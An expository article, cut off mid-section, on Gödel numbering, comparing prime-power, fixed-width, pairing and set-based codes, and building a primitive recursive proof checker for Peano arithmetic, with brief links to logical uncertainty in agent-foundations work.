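# Gödel numbering, primitive recursive proof checking, and agents that reason about provability

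## Formal proofs, computation and logical uncertainty

Gödel numbering assigns a natural number to every symbol, formula and proof of a formal language, so that questions about formulas and proofs become questions about numbers. Kurt Gödel introduced it in 1931 in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems I*, the paper that contains his two incompleteness theorems. Given two numbers, a simple program can check whether the first codes a proof of the formula that the second codes, and the language of arithmetic can express the same relation. Logicians use this to study what a theory can prove about its own proofs. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a program to reason and choose well, use it to study programs that act on proofs, rely on other programs' proofs, or assign probabilities to statements they have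 neither proved nor refuted.

### A formal theory and its proofs

A formal theory consists of a language, axioms and rules of inference, and a program must be able to check whether a given list of formulas is a proof in the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* divides this condition into two requirements. There must be a mechanical procedure for deciding whether any given formula is an axiom, and one for deciding whether any given step applies a rule correctly. A theory can have infinitely many axioms as long as it meets the first requirement.

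The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the first-order theory of the natural numbers with addition, multiplication and induction. "First-order" means that its variables range only over numbers, not over sets or properties of numbers. Its language has variables, signs for zero, addition, multiplication and equality, a sign S for "the successor of" (the next number), and the usual logical signs: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "if … then", ∀ for "for every", and ∃ for "there is". S0 names the number 1, SS0 names 2, and so on; logicians call such a name a numeral. Definitions greatly extend this small vocabulary. For example, "m is less than n" means that m + k = n for some k other than 0, and further definitions introduce factors and primes.

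Six of the axioms govern the basic signs:

- ∀x ¬(Sx = 0)
- ∀x∀y (Sx = Sy → x = y)
- ∀x (x + 0 = x)
- ∀x∀y (x + Sy = S(x + y))
- ∀x (x × 0 = 0)
- ∀x∀y (x × Sy = (x × y) + x)

The rest come from the scheme of induction. For every formula φ(x) of the language with a free variable x, PA has the axiom

φ(0) ∧ ∀x(φ(x) → φ(Sx)) → ∀x φ(x).

By the induction axiom for a formula φ, if 0 has the property φ expresses, and the property always passes from a number to its successor, then every number has it. Each of the infinitely many formulas φ has its own induction axiom, but a program can check whether a given formula is one of these axioms from its form alone. Replacing induction in Peano arithmetic with the axiom that every number other than 0 is a successor gives Robinson arithmetic, or Q, a much weaker theory that is still strong enough for a lot of what follows.

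A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows by a rule from earlier lines. The last line is the formula that the list proves. Here is a proof that 1 + 1 = 2:

1. ∀x∀y (x + Sy = S(x + y)), an axiom
2. S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), from line 1, with S0 for x and 0 for y
3. ∀x (x + 0 = x), an axiom
4. S0 + 0 = S0, from line 3, with S0 for x
5. S0 + S0 = SS0, from lines 2 and 4, replacing equals by equals

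A fully formal version would split lines 2, 4 and 5 into smaller steps, because logicians prefer to have few rules, even if that makes proofs longer. Gödel used only two rules in 1931. One leads from b and "if b then c" to c (modus ponens), and the other leads from a formula to the same formula with "for every v" in front.

### True, provable, consistent, sound

A sentence of PA is true if it holds of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on under ordinary addition and multiplication, and it is provable in PA if it is the last formula in some list that obeys the rules of proof. In ordinary usage, proving something normally means establishing that it is true. Peter Smith, in *An Introduction to Gödel's Theorems*, warns against carrying this habit into logic, where a theory "proves" whatever follows from its axioms, even if the axioms are false. A sentence can also have a definite truth value without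 any guarantee that PA can settle it. Anyone who knows school arithmetic can understand Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, and it is hard to believe that it is neither true nor false, but it doesn't follow that the axioms of PA suffice to prove or refute it.

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In classical logic an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so a single contradiction makes it useless. A theory is sound if it proves only true sentences. Every sound theory is consistent, since a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but some consistent theories are unsound. If PA is sound, there is a true sentence G that PA does not prove (Gödel showed how to construct one). Adding ¬G to PA's axioms produces a theory that is consistent, because a contradiction derived from ¬G would amount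 to a proof of G in PA, but unsound, because ¬G is false. Knowing that a theory is consistent is therefore not enough to conclude that its theorems are true.

Often an argument needs only a small part of soundness. A Σ1 sentence has the form "some number has property P", where a bounded search can check whether a given number has P. For example, "this program halts" means that the program halts after some number of steps, and we can check a given number by running the program for that many steps. A Π1 sentence has the form "every number has property P", with P checkable in the same way, such as "this program never halts". A theory is sound for Σ1 sentences if it proves no false ones, so any program it proves to halt does halt. The unsound theory of the last paragraph can fail to be sound even for Σ1 sentences, because if G is a Π1 sentence, as Gödel's is, then ¬G is equivalent to a false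 Σ1 sentence.

A consistent theory can prove that a program halts even though it never does. This is possible because the axioms of PA hold in unintended structures as well as in the natural numbers. These structures contain all the ordinary numbers plus nonstandard numbers, which are larger than every ordinary one. In such a structure, the sentence "there is a number at which the program halts" may be true because a nonstandard number satisfies it, although no ordinary number does.

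### Checking a proof and searching for one

A function is computable if some program, given any input, produces the right value after finitely many steps. Mathematicians had relied on an intuitive idea of mechanical method since antiquity, but they needed an exact definition to prove general theorems about what no such method can do. Gödel in 1934, Alonzo Church in 1936 and Alan Turing in 1936–37 each proposed one, and the three proved equivalent. The claim that these definitions capture the intuitive idea is called the Church–Turing thesis.

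A set is decidable if a program can take any candidate and correctly answer whether it belongs. A set is computably enumerable ("recursively enumerable" in older texts) if a program can list its members one after another, possibly forever. An item that belongs to the set will eventually appear on the list, but if it doesn't belong, we would wait forever without learning this from the list. A computably enumerable set is decidable exactly when another program can list its non-members. We can then run both programs side by side until the item appears on one of the lists.

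Proof checking is decidable. Given a list of formulas, the checker compares each line with the axioms and with the lines above it. If the list has a hundred lines and a rule takes two premises, checking the last line against that rule means trying at most 99 × 99 pairs of premises. The procedure requires no insight, and it always ends by determining whether the list is a proof.

A program can search for a proof of a sentence by generating every finite string of symbols, shorter strings first, and running the checker on each. The program finds a proof if one exists and otherwise runs forever. The theorems of PA are therefore computably enumerable. For some theories, a program can decide whether φ is a theorem by searching for proofs of φ and ¬φ at the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication. It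 is complete, meaning that it proves or refutes every sentence of its language, so the double search always stops. If PA is consistent, it is incomplete, so the double search sometimes runs forever, and no other program can decide which sentences are theorems of PA.

A program that searches only for proofs below a certain length always stops, but if it finds none, it has ruled out only proofs below that length. The limit also has to be small. An alphabet of twenty symbols gives about 10¹³⁰ strings of a hundred symbols, and no computer could check them all, even though the checker could test any one of them in an instant.

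### The problem Gödel faced in 1931

In 1921 the mathematician David Hilbert proposed to put all of mathematics into a formal theory and then to prove the theory consistent, using only elementary reasoning about finite objects. Consistency is a claim about proofs, namely that no list of formulas that obeys the rules ends in a contradiction such as 0 = S0. Gödel set out to contribute to this programme. Zach, in *Kurt Gödel, ‘Über formal unentscheidbare Sätze der Principia mathematica und verwandter Systeme I’*, relates, following the logician Hao Wang, that Gödel was trying to prove the consistency of analysis (the theory of the real numbers) on the assumption that arithmetic is consistent. To do this he needed to define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, and he found that no such definition exists. He could define provability within arithmetic, so provability and truth cannot coincide.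 A theory that proves only true sentences must therefore leave some true sentences unproved.

This argument depends on defining provability in arithmetic. The variables of PA range over numbers, not formulas or lists of formulas, so "there is a proof of 0 = S0 in PA" is not itself a sentence of PA. Gödel observed that the basic signs of a language can be any sort of object, so he let them be numbers. A formula is then a finite sequence of numbers, and a proof is a finite sequence of such sequences. In a footnote, Gödel calls the result an "isomorphic image" of the formal system in arithmetic, meaning that every fact about formulas and proofs has an exact counterpart among the numbers. Negation, for example, becomes a function that turns the number of a formula into the number of its negation. Smith compares this to a university department that numbers its students so that the first digit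 shows whether a student is an undergraduate and the next two show the year of admission. Anyone who knows the code can read facts about students off the numbers and calculate with them.

When Gödel announced his result at a conference in Königsberg in September 1930, he still represented formulas as sequences of numbers. Set theory and the system of *Principia Mathematica* can handle sequences directly, but the language of addition and multiplication cannot. John von Neumann, who was in the audience, asked whether there were undecidable sentences in number theory itself. According to Zach, the question prompted Gödel to find a way to express facts about sequences in purely arithmetical terms. Gödel submitted the paper that November, and it appeared in January 1931. It encodes each sequence as a single number using powers of primes.

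### Logical uncertainty

A reasoner with a perfect proof checker but limited time will be unsure about many sentences that it could in principle settle. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows exactly which program the computer runs may still not know its output, either because the input depends on a coin toss they did not see, or because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd and they have not done the calculation. They have to look at the coin to learn how it landed, but anyone who knows the definition of π can calculate the digit without observing anything new.

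Uncertainty about the coin is empirical, while uncertainty about the digit is logical. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things already known, and more computation could reduce it without new observations. Standard probability theory does not allow for it, because the theory treats the reasoner as certain of every logical truth from the start. The statistician Leonard Savage illustrated the problem with a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, that person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Ian Hacking replied that the problem is entirely general, arising wherever one claim is a logical consequence of others.

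An idealised agent can avoid logical uncertainty by being large enough. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes Alexei, a video-game player who can hold an entire game in his head. He may not know which game he is playing, but he knows what every sequence of button presses would lead to in any given game, so his uncertainty is entirely empirical. An agent that is part of the world it acts on is smaller than that world and cannot store it in full detail, let alone work out all the consequences of what it does store.

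Questions that fall under logical uncertainty differ in whether a computation is sure to settle them. Any given digit of π can be found by a calculation that is sure to end. No one knows whether a search for a proof or refutation of the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, would ever stop. Garrabrant and colleagues recall being tempted to raise their confidence in the conjecture when Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, and they ask how much such a result should raise it. If PA neither proves nor refutes a sentence, searching PA's proofs will not settle it, but an agent may still need some degree of confidence in the sentence in order to act.

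Gödel numbering gives every formula and every proof its own number, so that arithmetic can describe proofs. A primitive recursive checker, which uses only loops whose length is fixed before they start, tests whether one number codes a proof of the formula coded by another. Some arithmetical formula holds of exactly the pairs that the checker accepts, and putting "there is an x" in front of it, where x stands for the proof's number, gives a formula for provability. It also matters what Peano arithmetic proves about this formula, because it can prove different things about two formulas that hold of exactly the same numbers. Substituting codes into formulas makes it possible to construct a sentence that is provably equivalent to a claim about its own code, and a program that reasons about its own source code. The agent that Demski and Garrabrant examine uses this construction to search for proofs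 about what would follow from each of its possible actions, and then acts on what it finds.

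## Choosing a code for formulas and proofs

A program that works on numbers instead of formulas needs a code that meets four requirements. First, a program must be able to compute the code of any expression. Second, no two expressions may share a code. Third, a program must be able to tell whether a given number codes an expression and, if so, which one. Fourth, operations on formulas, such as putting ¬ in front of one or replacing a variable by a numeral, must correspond to functions on codes that a program can easily compute. Many codes meet these requirements, but they differ enormously in the size of the numbers they produce.

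### Products of prime powers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* sets out a version of the code that Gödel used in 1931. It writes the successor sign as a stroke after a term, so 0' means the same as S0, and 0'' the same as SS0. Each symbol first gets a symbol number:

| Symbol | 0 | ' | + | × | = | ( | ) | → | ¬ | ∀ | xᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
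| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 + i |

The signs ∧ and ∃ need no numbers, because ¬, → and ∀ suffice to define them. The order of the symbols is arbitrary, but it must stay fixed once chosen.

With these numbers, "0=0" becomes the sequence (1, 5, 1). To turn a sequence into a single number, we raise the first prime to the first entry, the second prime to the second entry and so on, and multiply the results:

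⌜0=0⌝ = 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2 × 243 × 5 = 2430.

If 0 had the symbol number 6 instead of 1, the same formula would have the code 2⁶ × 3⁵ × 5⁶ = 243,000,000.

Decoding works because every number greater than 1 is a product of primes in only one way, apart from their order. For example, 18 = 2¹ × 3², so 18 codes the sequence (1, 2), which is the expression 0'. A decoder can divide by 2 as often as possible, then by 3, then by 5, and so on until 1 remains, although factoring large numbers is hard in general. Some numbers code no sequence. For example, 10 = 2 × 5 skips the prime 3. Others code strings that are not formulas. For example, 32 = 2⁵ codes a lone equals sign.

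Operations on formulas become operations on exponents. The formula ¬0=0 is the sequence (9, 1, 5, 1), with code 2⁹ × 3 × 5⁵ × 7 = 33,600,000. A program can compute this from 2430, the code of 0=0, by moving each exponent to the next prime and putting a 9 on the prime 2. Substitution is slightly more complicated. The formula x₀=0 has the code 2¹¹ × 3⁵ × 5 = 2,488,320, and replacing x₀ with 0' produces 0'=0, with code 2 × 3² × 5⁵ × 7 = 393,750. A program can compute 393,750 from 2,488,320 and 18, the code of 0'. Replacing a variable with a numeral will matter more than any other operation on codes, since it allows the numeral for a formula's own code to be substituted into that formula.

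A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it can be coded the same way, with the codes of its lines as exponents. If every sentence of the form t=t is an axiom, then "0=0" is a one-line proof, and its code as a proof is 2²⁴³⁰, which has 732 digits. Under the encyclopedia's symbol numbers, 2²⁴³⁰ is also the code of the single variable x₂₄₁₉, whose symbol number is 2430, so a program must be told whether to read a number as an expression or as a proof. Gödel's own symbol numbers were all odd, which removes the ambiguity because the exponent of 2 is then odd in the code of a formula and even in the code of a proof.

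### Digits instead of exponents

Computers commonly store text by giving each character the same number of bits. Four bits can hold the numbers from 0 to 15, so using a four-bit code is the same as writing the symbol numbers one after another as digits in base 16. "0=0" becomes 0001 0101 0001, which is 1 × 256 + 5 × 16 + 1 = 337. Negating this formula puts the digit 9 in front, which gives 9 × 4096 + 337 = 37,201.

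There are infinitely many variables, so four bits per symbol cannot give each one its own number. *On the Invariance of Gödel's Second Theorem with regard to Numberings* (Grabmayr 2018) describes a standard solution, which writes the nth variable as the letter v followed by n copies of a mark. If v is numbered 11, the mark 12, and a sign that ends each line of a proof 13, then every formula and proof of PA can be written with four bits per symbol, and the number 0 stays unused.

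The formula for 1 + 1 = 2, written 0'+0'=0'', is the sequence (1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 5, 1, 2, 2). Its prime-power code is

2¹ × 3² × 5³ × 7¹ × 11² × 13⁵ × 17¹ × 19² × 23² = 2,297,177,137,241,736,750,

or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, while its four-bit code is 4,883,370,274, or about 4.9 × 10⁹. For proofs the gap is far wider:

| | Prime powers | Four bits per symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Formula 0=0 | 2430 | 337 |
| Formula 0'+0'=0'' | about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | about 4.9 × 10⁹ |
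| One-line proof of 0=0 | 732 digits | 5,405 |
| Five-line proof of 0'+0'=0'' | over 2 × 10¹⁸ digits | 76 digits |

The last row refers to the proof from the two addition axioms. The proof's fifth line is the formula itself, so the proof's prime-power code contains the factor 11 raised to the power 2.3 × 10¹⁸. In the four-bit code, the five lines and their end signs take 63 symbols, or 252 bits. Prime powers are tolerable for formulas, where the exponents are small symbol numbers, but in a proof's code the exponents are themselves codes of formulas. A four-bit code grows by only four bits with each added symbol, however the symbols are arranged.

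Symbol codes can vary in length. The Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute lecture slides *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* give each symbol a decimal number whose first digit is from 1 to 7 and whose later digits, if any, are 8s or 9s. The variables x₀, x₁ and x₂ get 5, 59 and 599. Joining the numbers end to end codes the axiom ∀x (x + 0 = x) as 3954178815199719199519. A decoder finds the start of each symbol by looking for digits from 1 to 7, so this code can accommodate infinitely many variables without building them from marks.

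Another option is to list all strings by length, alphabetically within each length, and code each string by its place in the list. *Self-reference Upfront* (2020) treats this ordering as an important example of a numbering. If the alphabet consists of the ten symbols before xᵢ in the encyclopedia's table, the letter v and its mark, and the empty string has place 0, then "0=0" has place 205. Every number codes exactly one string, but most strings are not formulas.

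### Pairs and sets

The codes so far treat a formula as a string. A formula is also a tree, in which a sign such as → joins two smaller formulas, and a code can follow the tree instead. O'Connor (2005), in *Essential Incompleteness of Arithmetic Verified by Coq*, did this in a proof of the first incompleteness theorem that he checked with the proof assistant Coq. He used Cantor's pairing function, which assigns a different number to every pair of numbers and leaves no number out:

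pair(a, b) = a + (1 + 2 + … + (a + b)).

O'Connor gave each way of building a formula its own number and paired that number with the codes of the parts. Suppose the term 0 has the code 1, and = and ¬ keep the numbers 5 and 9. Then the two sides of "0=0" together have the code pair(1, 1) = 4, the whole formula has the code pair(5, 4) = 50, and its negation has the code pair(9, 50) = 1779. The pairs record the structure, so brackets are unnecessary. Negating a formula takes a single pairing, and a function defined by going through a formula part by part carries over directly to codes.

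O'Connor chose pairing because it spared him from proving theorems about prime factorisation inside Coq. He still needed Gödel's β function to express functions on codes in the formal theory. The β function lets arithmetic describe a stored sequence using only addition and multiplication. Pairing can also produce very large codes. The pair of a and b is roughly half the square of their sum, so each further level of nesting can double the number of digits. This makes pairing better suited to shallow, balanced trees than to long chains. With the stroke numbered 2 as before, the terms 0', 0'', 0''' and 0'''' get the codes 8, 57, 1772 and 1,574,427.

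Formulas can also be coded as hereditarily finite sets instead of numbers. These are the empty set and every finite set whose members are hereditarily finite sets already built. Paulson (2014), in *A Machine-Assisted Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, used a formal theory of these sets to check both incompleteness theorems with the proof assistant Isabelle, following a detailed treatment by Świerczkowski. The theory has a name for the empty set, 0, and an operation x ◁ y that adds y to x as a new member. It codes the ordered pair of x and y as the set {{x}, {x, y}}, and the codes of formulas are built from such pairs.

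As a computer scientist, Paulson saw no obvious reason to call {{x}, {x, y}} a more natural pair than the number 2ˣ3ʸ. For him, the advantage of sets was that they saved the work of developing prime factorisation or the Chinese remainder theorem inside the formal theory. His formal derivations reached the first incompleteness theorem without defining addition, and the second needed a few laws of addition but no multiplication. According to Paulson's *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2015), O'Connor and John Harrison used arithmetic in their machine-checked proofs, while Natarajan Shankar, like Paulson, used sets.

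A number has only one name of the form SS…S0, but a set can have several, because its members can be added in any order. The set {0, {0}} is both (0 ◁ 0) ◁ (0 ◁ 0) and (0 ◁ (0 ◁ 0)) ◁ 0. The proofs have to pass from a set to the code of a term that names it, and it is not obvious which term to use. One remedy is to order the sets by assigning each one a number, the sum of 2ⁿ over the numbers n of its members. The empty set gets 0, {0} gets 2⁰ = 1, {{0}} gets 2¹ = 2, and {0, {0}} gets 2⁰ + 2¹ = 3. Paulson judged that formalising this ordering would take considerable work. He found that the proof works if it relates a set to its possible terms without choosing one.

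The same assignment turns any code made of sets into a code made of numbers, but the numbers are huge. The ordered pair of the sets numbered 1 and 5 gets 2² + 2³⁴ = 17,179,869,188, compared with 22 under Cantor's function. Coding by sets is therefore much better suited to keeping proofs about codes short than to writing the codes as numbers.

### How a theory names a code

A sentence of arithmetic about a formula has to contain a name for the formula's code. In unary notation, the numeral for 2430, the code of "0=0", is 2,430 copies of S followed by a 0, so naming this three-symbol formula takes 2,431 symbols. The unary numeral for 2²⁴³⁰, the code of the one-line proof of "0=0", is too long to write down.

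Binary numerals are much shorter than unary ones. *Characterizations of interpretability in bounded arithmetic* (2016) defines them by recursion. The numeral for 0 is 0. If t is the numeral for n, then the numeral for 2n is SS0 × t and the numeral for 2n + 1 is S(SS0 × t). With a pair of brackets around every product, the numeral for 2430 has 81 symbols and the numeral for 2²⁴³⁰ has 14,588. Doubling a number adds six symbols to its binary numeral but nearly doubles the length of its unary numeral. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) builds much the same terms by reading the binary digits from left to right, repeatedly doubling and adding the next digit. PA proves that the unary and binary numerals for a given number are equal, so the choice does not affect which facts about that number are provable.

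The choice of numerals affects the length of proofs. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) measures a proof by its total number of symbols, and a proof of a sentence about n must contain that sentence. With unary numerals, the proof therefore has more than n symbols, even if the fact is easy to prove. With binary numerals, this minimum grows only with the logarithm of n. For example, a proof limited to a thousand symbols could not contain the unary numeral for 2430. The choice therefore matters for an agent that searches only for proofs below a certain length. It matters less for coarser questions. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* could have used unary numerals, because its upper bounds need only be polynomial in n.

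*Incompleteness in the finite domain* relies on a fact that holds only with the shorter numerals. If m codes a proof of the sentence with code n, then a weak theory of arithmetic has a proof of Prf(m, n) whose length is at most polynomial in the number of binary digits of m and n. With unary numerals, the sentence Prf(m, n) would itself be exponentially long in the number of those digits, so any proof of it would exceed the bound.

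Unary numerals cause a further problem in very weak theories. The unary numeral for n has n + 1 symbols, so, as *Characterizations of interpretability in bounded arithmetic* points out, its code is about 2ⁿ⁺¹ even in an economical coding. Bounded arithmetic, a family of theories weaker than PA, does not prove that 2ⁿ exists for every n, so it cannot prove that every unary numeral has a code.

### Codes that fail

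Numbering the symbols from 0 instead of 1 can give different sequences the same code number. Suppose the symbol 0 gets the number 0 and = keeps 5. In the prime-power code, "=" becomes 2⁵ = 32. But "=0" becomes 2⁵ × 3⁰, which is also 32 because any prime to the power 0 is 1, as is the number for "=00". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's code allows only positive entries for this reason. In a four-bit code, leading zeros do not change the number, so "0=0" and "=0" would both get 80. Numbering the symbols from 1 fixes both problems, as does storing the length of each sequence along with it.

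A numbering can also fail by giving every expression its own code without any mechanical way to compute that code. Grabmayr describes how to build such a numbering from any set of expressions. If the set is the true sentences of arithmetic, the kth true sentence in some list gets the code 2k, and the kth expression in a list of all the others gets 2k + 1. A program given a sentence's code can then tell whether the sentence is true by checking whether the code is even. The formula ∃y (y + y = x) therefore defines truth in arithmetic, although Gödel had found that no formula could do so under his own numbering.

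Checking whether a code is even is easy because the work of deciding which sentences are true has gone into assigning the codes. The numbering exists as a mathematical object, but no program can compute it. Such a program could decide every sentence of the form "this program halts" by coding the sentence and looking at the last digit, which Turing proved impossible in 1936. The numbering doesn't contradict Gödel's result either, because Gödel's proof requires arithmetic to define substitution on codes, and arithmetic cannot do so under this numbering. Giving the even codes to the theorems of a theory instead of the truths produces an apparent counterexample to the second incompleteness theorem, again because the difficult work has gone into assigning the codes.

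A less crude numbering can fail too. For certain theories, Grabmayr constructs a numbering under which conjunction and quantification correspond to computable functions on codes, but negation does not. Under this numbering, a formula that needs only a bounded search still picks out exactly the codes of the theorems. Because negation is not computable on codes, substitution into complex formulas is not either. An acceptable numbering must therefore make every operation that builds formulas computable on codes.

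Under Smith's criterion, a numbering is acceptable if a program can translate its codes into those of a standard numbering and back. Grabmayr objects that this works only because everyone already takes the standard numbering to be computable. If one of the faulty numberings served as the standard, the wrong numberings would satisfy the criterion. He proposes a condition that refers to no other numbering. It requires that a program can decide which numbers are codes, and that each operation that builds expressions corresponds to a computable function on codes.

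Grabmayr's condition presupposes that all expressions come from a finite alphabet, which is another reason to build variables from a letter and a mark. With infinitely many separate variable symbols, someone could give xᵢ an even symbol number exactly when the ith program halts, so the symbol numbers would encode a solution to the halting problem. A finite alphabet prevents this because a program can always contain a finite table of symbol numbers.

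By a theorem that Grabmayr takes from Anatoly Mal'cev (1961), a program can then translate between any two numberings that meet the condition. To translate between the first two codes above, for example, it reads the exponents 1, 5 and 1 from 2430 and writes them as base-16 digits, which gives 337. A set of formulas that is decidable under one such numbering is therefore decidable under all of them, and the same holds for computably enumerable sets. A proof checker written for four-bit codes can also check prime-power codes if it translates them first.

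## Writing the proof checker as a primitive recursive function

It seems clear that a program could check proofs in Peano arithmetic. For the simpler task of recognising formulas, the RPI slides note that if we believe a program could do it, decidability follows from the Church–Turing thesis. The slides call that argument "lazy" and build the test explicitly instead. An explicit construction shows that the checker needs only loops whose length is fixed in advance, and it divides the work into steps small enough to express in arithmetic. Gödel gave such a construction in 1931. He called the functions he used "recursive", but that word has since come to mean "computable", so logicians now call them primitive recursive.

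### Loops of fixed length

Primitive recursive functions take natural numbers as inputs and have natural numbers as values. The basic ones are:

- zero, which has the value 0 for every input
- successor, S(x) = x + 1
- the projections, each of which returns one of its inputs unchanged, such as P(x, y, z) = y

Two operations produce further functions. Composition uses the values of some functions as the inputs of another, as in f(x) = g(h(x), k(x)). Primitive recursion takes two functions g and h and defines a new function f by

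f(0, x) = g(x)
f(n + 1, x) = h(n, f(n, x), x),

where x can stand for several inputs or for none. A function is primitive recursive if finitely many uses of composition and primitive recursion produce it from the basic functions.

To compute f(n, x), a program starts with g(x) and runs a loop n times. Each pass replaces the current value v with h(i, v, x), where i is the number of passes already made. Nothing inside the loop can change the number of passes.

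Addition is repeated succession, defined by 0 + x = x and (n + 1) + x = S(n + x). In the notation of *computability, arithmetic* (2024), R(g, h) is the function that g and h define by primitive recursion. Addition is then R(P¹₁, S ∘ P³₂), where P³₂ returns the second of its three inputs, here the sum so far. Multiplication is repeated addition, and exponentiation is repeated multiplication.

Subtraction needs an adjustment because there are no negative numbers. The predecessor function takes 0 to 0 and n + 1 to n. Truncated subtraction, x ∸ n, applies it n times to x, so 5 ∸ 2 = 3 but 2 ∸ 5 = 0. This lets us treat relations as functions that equal 1 when the relation holds and 0 otherwise. For example, 1 ∸ (x ∸ y) is 1 exactly when x ≤ y. If c and d are the values of two relations, 1 ∸ c expresses "not" and c × d expresses "and".

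### Bounded search

A program can test whether some number up to n has a property R by adding the values R(0), R(1), …, R(n) and checking whether the sum is greater than 0. Multiplying the values instead tests whether every number up to n has the property. Both tests use loops of fixed length.

To find the least such number, Gödel defines a function χ with χ(0) = 0. The value of χ(n + 1) is n + 1 if R(n + 1) holds, R(0) fails and χ(n) = 0. Otherwise, it is χ(n). For example, if R(z) means that z × z is at least 10, the values of χ are 0, 0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 4 and so on. If χ(n) = 0, either R(0) holds or no number up to n has the property, and testing R(0) distinguishes these cases.

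Every search in the checker needs a bound that can be computed from the inputs before the search begins. Without a bound, a search could run forever, and no loop of fixed length could carry it out.

Divisibility is the first example. A number y divides x if x = y × z for some z ≤ x. A prime is a number greater than 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. Let p(n) be the n-th prime, starting from p(1) = 2. To find the prime after p(n), we only need to search up to p(n)! + 1, because dividing that number by any prime up to p(n) leaves remainder 1, so its prime factors are all larger than p(n). For the prime after 7, the bound is 7! + 1 = 5041. The search finds 11 and keeps that answer through the remaining numbers up to the bound.

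### Reading and joining sequences

In the prime-power code, the n-th entry of a sequence is the exponent of p(n) in its code x. We define entry(x, n) as the least y ≤ x such that p(n)ʸ divides x and p(n)ʸ⁺¹ does not. For 2430, the code of 0=0, the entries are 1, 5 and 1, followed by zeros. The length len(x) is the least n ≤ x for which entry(x, n + 1) = 0, which is 3 for 2430.

A separate test, Seq(x), rejects numbers whose factorization skips a prime, such as 10. The length and entry functions still return values for these numbers, since primitive recursive functions are defined for every input.

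To join two sequences, we move the entries of the second onto the primes that follow those of the first. If x has length m, then x ⌢ y is x multiplied by p(m + i) to the power entry(y, i), for each i from 1 to len(y). Joining 2⁹, the code of a lone ¬, to 2430 gives

2⁹ ⌢ 2430 = 2⁹ × 3¹ × 5⁵ × 7¹ = 33,600,000,

the code of ¬0=0. Gödel defined the same operation by a search. He looked for the least number with the right entries, up to a bound that in this example would be 7²⁹⁴², a number of 2,487 digits. The bound is very wasteful, but he only needed one that was certain to be large enough.

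With joining available, the operations that build formulas are short:

neg(x) = 2⁹ ⌢ x
imp(x, y) = 2⁶ ⌢ x ⌢ 2⁸ ⌢ y ⌢ 2⁷
all(v, x) = 2¹⁰ ⌢ v ⌢ x

They turn the codes of φ and ψ into the codes of ¬φ, (φ→ψ) and ∀vφ.

### Terms and formulas

A term is 0, a variable, or an expression built from other terms by adding a stroke or by putting + or × between two of them, with brackets around any part that itself contains + or ×. The code of a variable has the form 2¹¹⁺ⁱ, which is easy to test. For longer terms, the checker looks for a formation sequence, a list of expressions in which each one is 0, a variable, or built from earlier ones, and which ends in the term itself. The RPI slides give an example that becomes, in the present notation:

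1. 0
2. 0'
3. 0'×0
4. 0'×(0'×0)

Term(x) holds if some number y codes a formation sequence whose last entry is x. Checking a given y involves only joining entries and comparing the results, but the search for y needs a bound. A term with k symbols has a formation sequence with at most k entries, because each step contributes its own 0, variable, stroke, + or ×. No entry has a code larger than x, so the code of the sequence is at most p(k)^(k × x). For example, the term 0' has code 18 and two symbols, so the bound is 3³⁶, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁷. Its formation sequence "0, 0'" has the code 2² × 3¹⁸, about 1.5 × 10⁹.

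Formulas work the same way, starting with equations s=t between terms and building the others with neg, imp and all. Open Logic Project's *Arithmetization of Syntax* uses a similar bound for terms, but its sketch for formulas wrongly says that the code of the formation sequence is smaller than x. That code contains x as an exponent, so it is always larger than x, and a search that stopped at x would reject every formula. Using the bound for terms fixes the definition. Gödel's own bound allowed for k² entries, more than the sequence needs.

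### Substitution

Replacing a variable v by a term t changes only the free occurrences of v, which are those outside every part of the form ∀vψ. To test whether the n-th symbol of a formula lies inside such a part, Gödel searched for a way to split the formula into three pieces so that the middle piece has the form ∀vψ and contains the n-th symbol. Each piece has a code no larger than the formula's, so the search is bounded.

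The substitution function then goes through the formula from left to right. As in the Open Logic Project definition, it copies every symbol except free occurrences of v, which it replaces with t. In the notation used here, it also adds brackets if t contains + or × and becomes part of a larger term. To substitute 0' for x₀ in x₀=0, it starts with the empty sequence, whose code is 1, and inserts 0' to get 18. It then copies = to get 56,250, and 0 to get 393,750, the code of 0'=0.

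Another function, num, gives the code of the numeral for n. It is defined by num(0) = 2 and num(n + 1) = num(n) ⌢ 2², because each successive numeral adds a stroke. Composing num with substitution gives the code of φ(n) from the code of φ(x) and the number n.

Substitution can go wrong if t contains a variable that a quantifier in the formula would bind. The sentence ∀x∃y ¬x=y means that for every number there is a different one. Substituting y for x in ∃y ¬x=y gives ∃y ¬y=y, which means that some number differs from itself. The checker must therefore test that no variable in t would become bound.

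### From axioms to Prf

A formula is an axiom if it has one of finitely many forms. To recognise instances of the common propositional scheme ψ→(χ→ψ), the checker searches for formula codes b and c below n such that n = imp(b, imp(c, b)). It recognises axioms of the form t=t by searching for a term code t such that n = t ⌢ 2⁵ ⌢ t. For the quantifier axiom ∀vφ→φ(t), it searches for the codes of φ, v and t and applies the substitution function.

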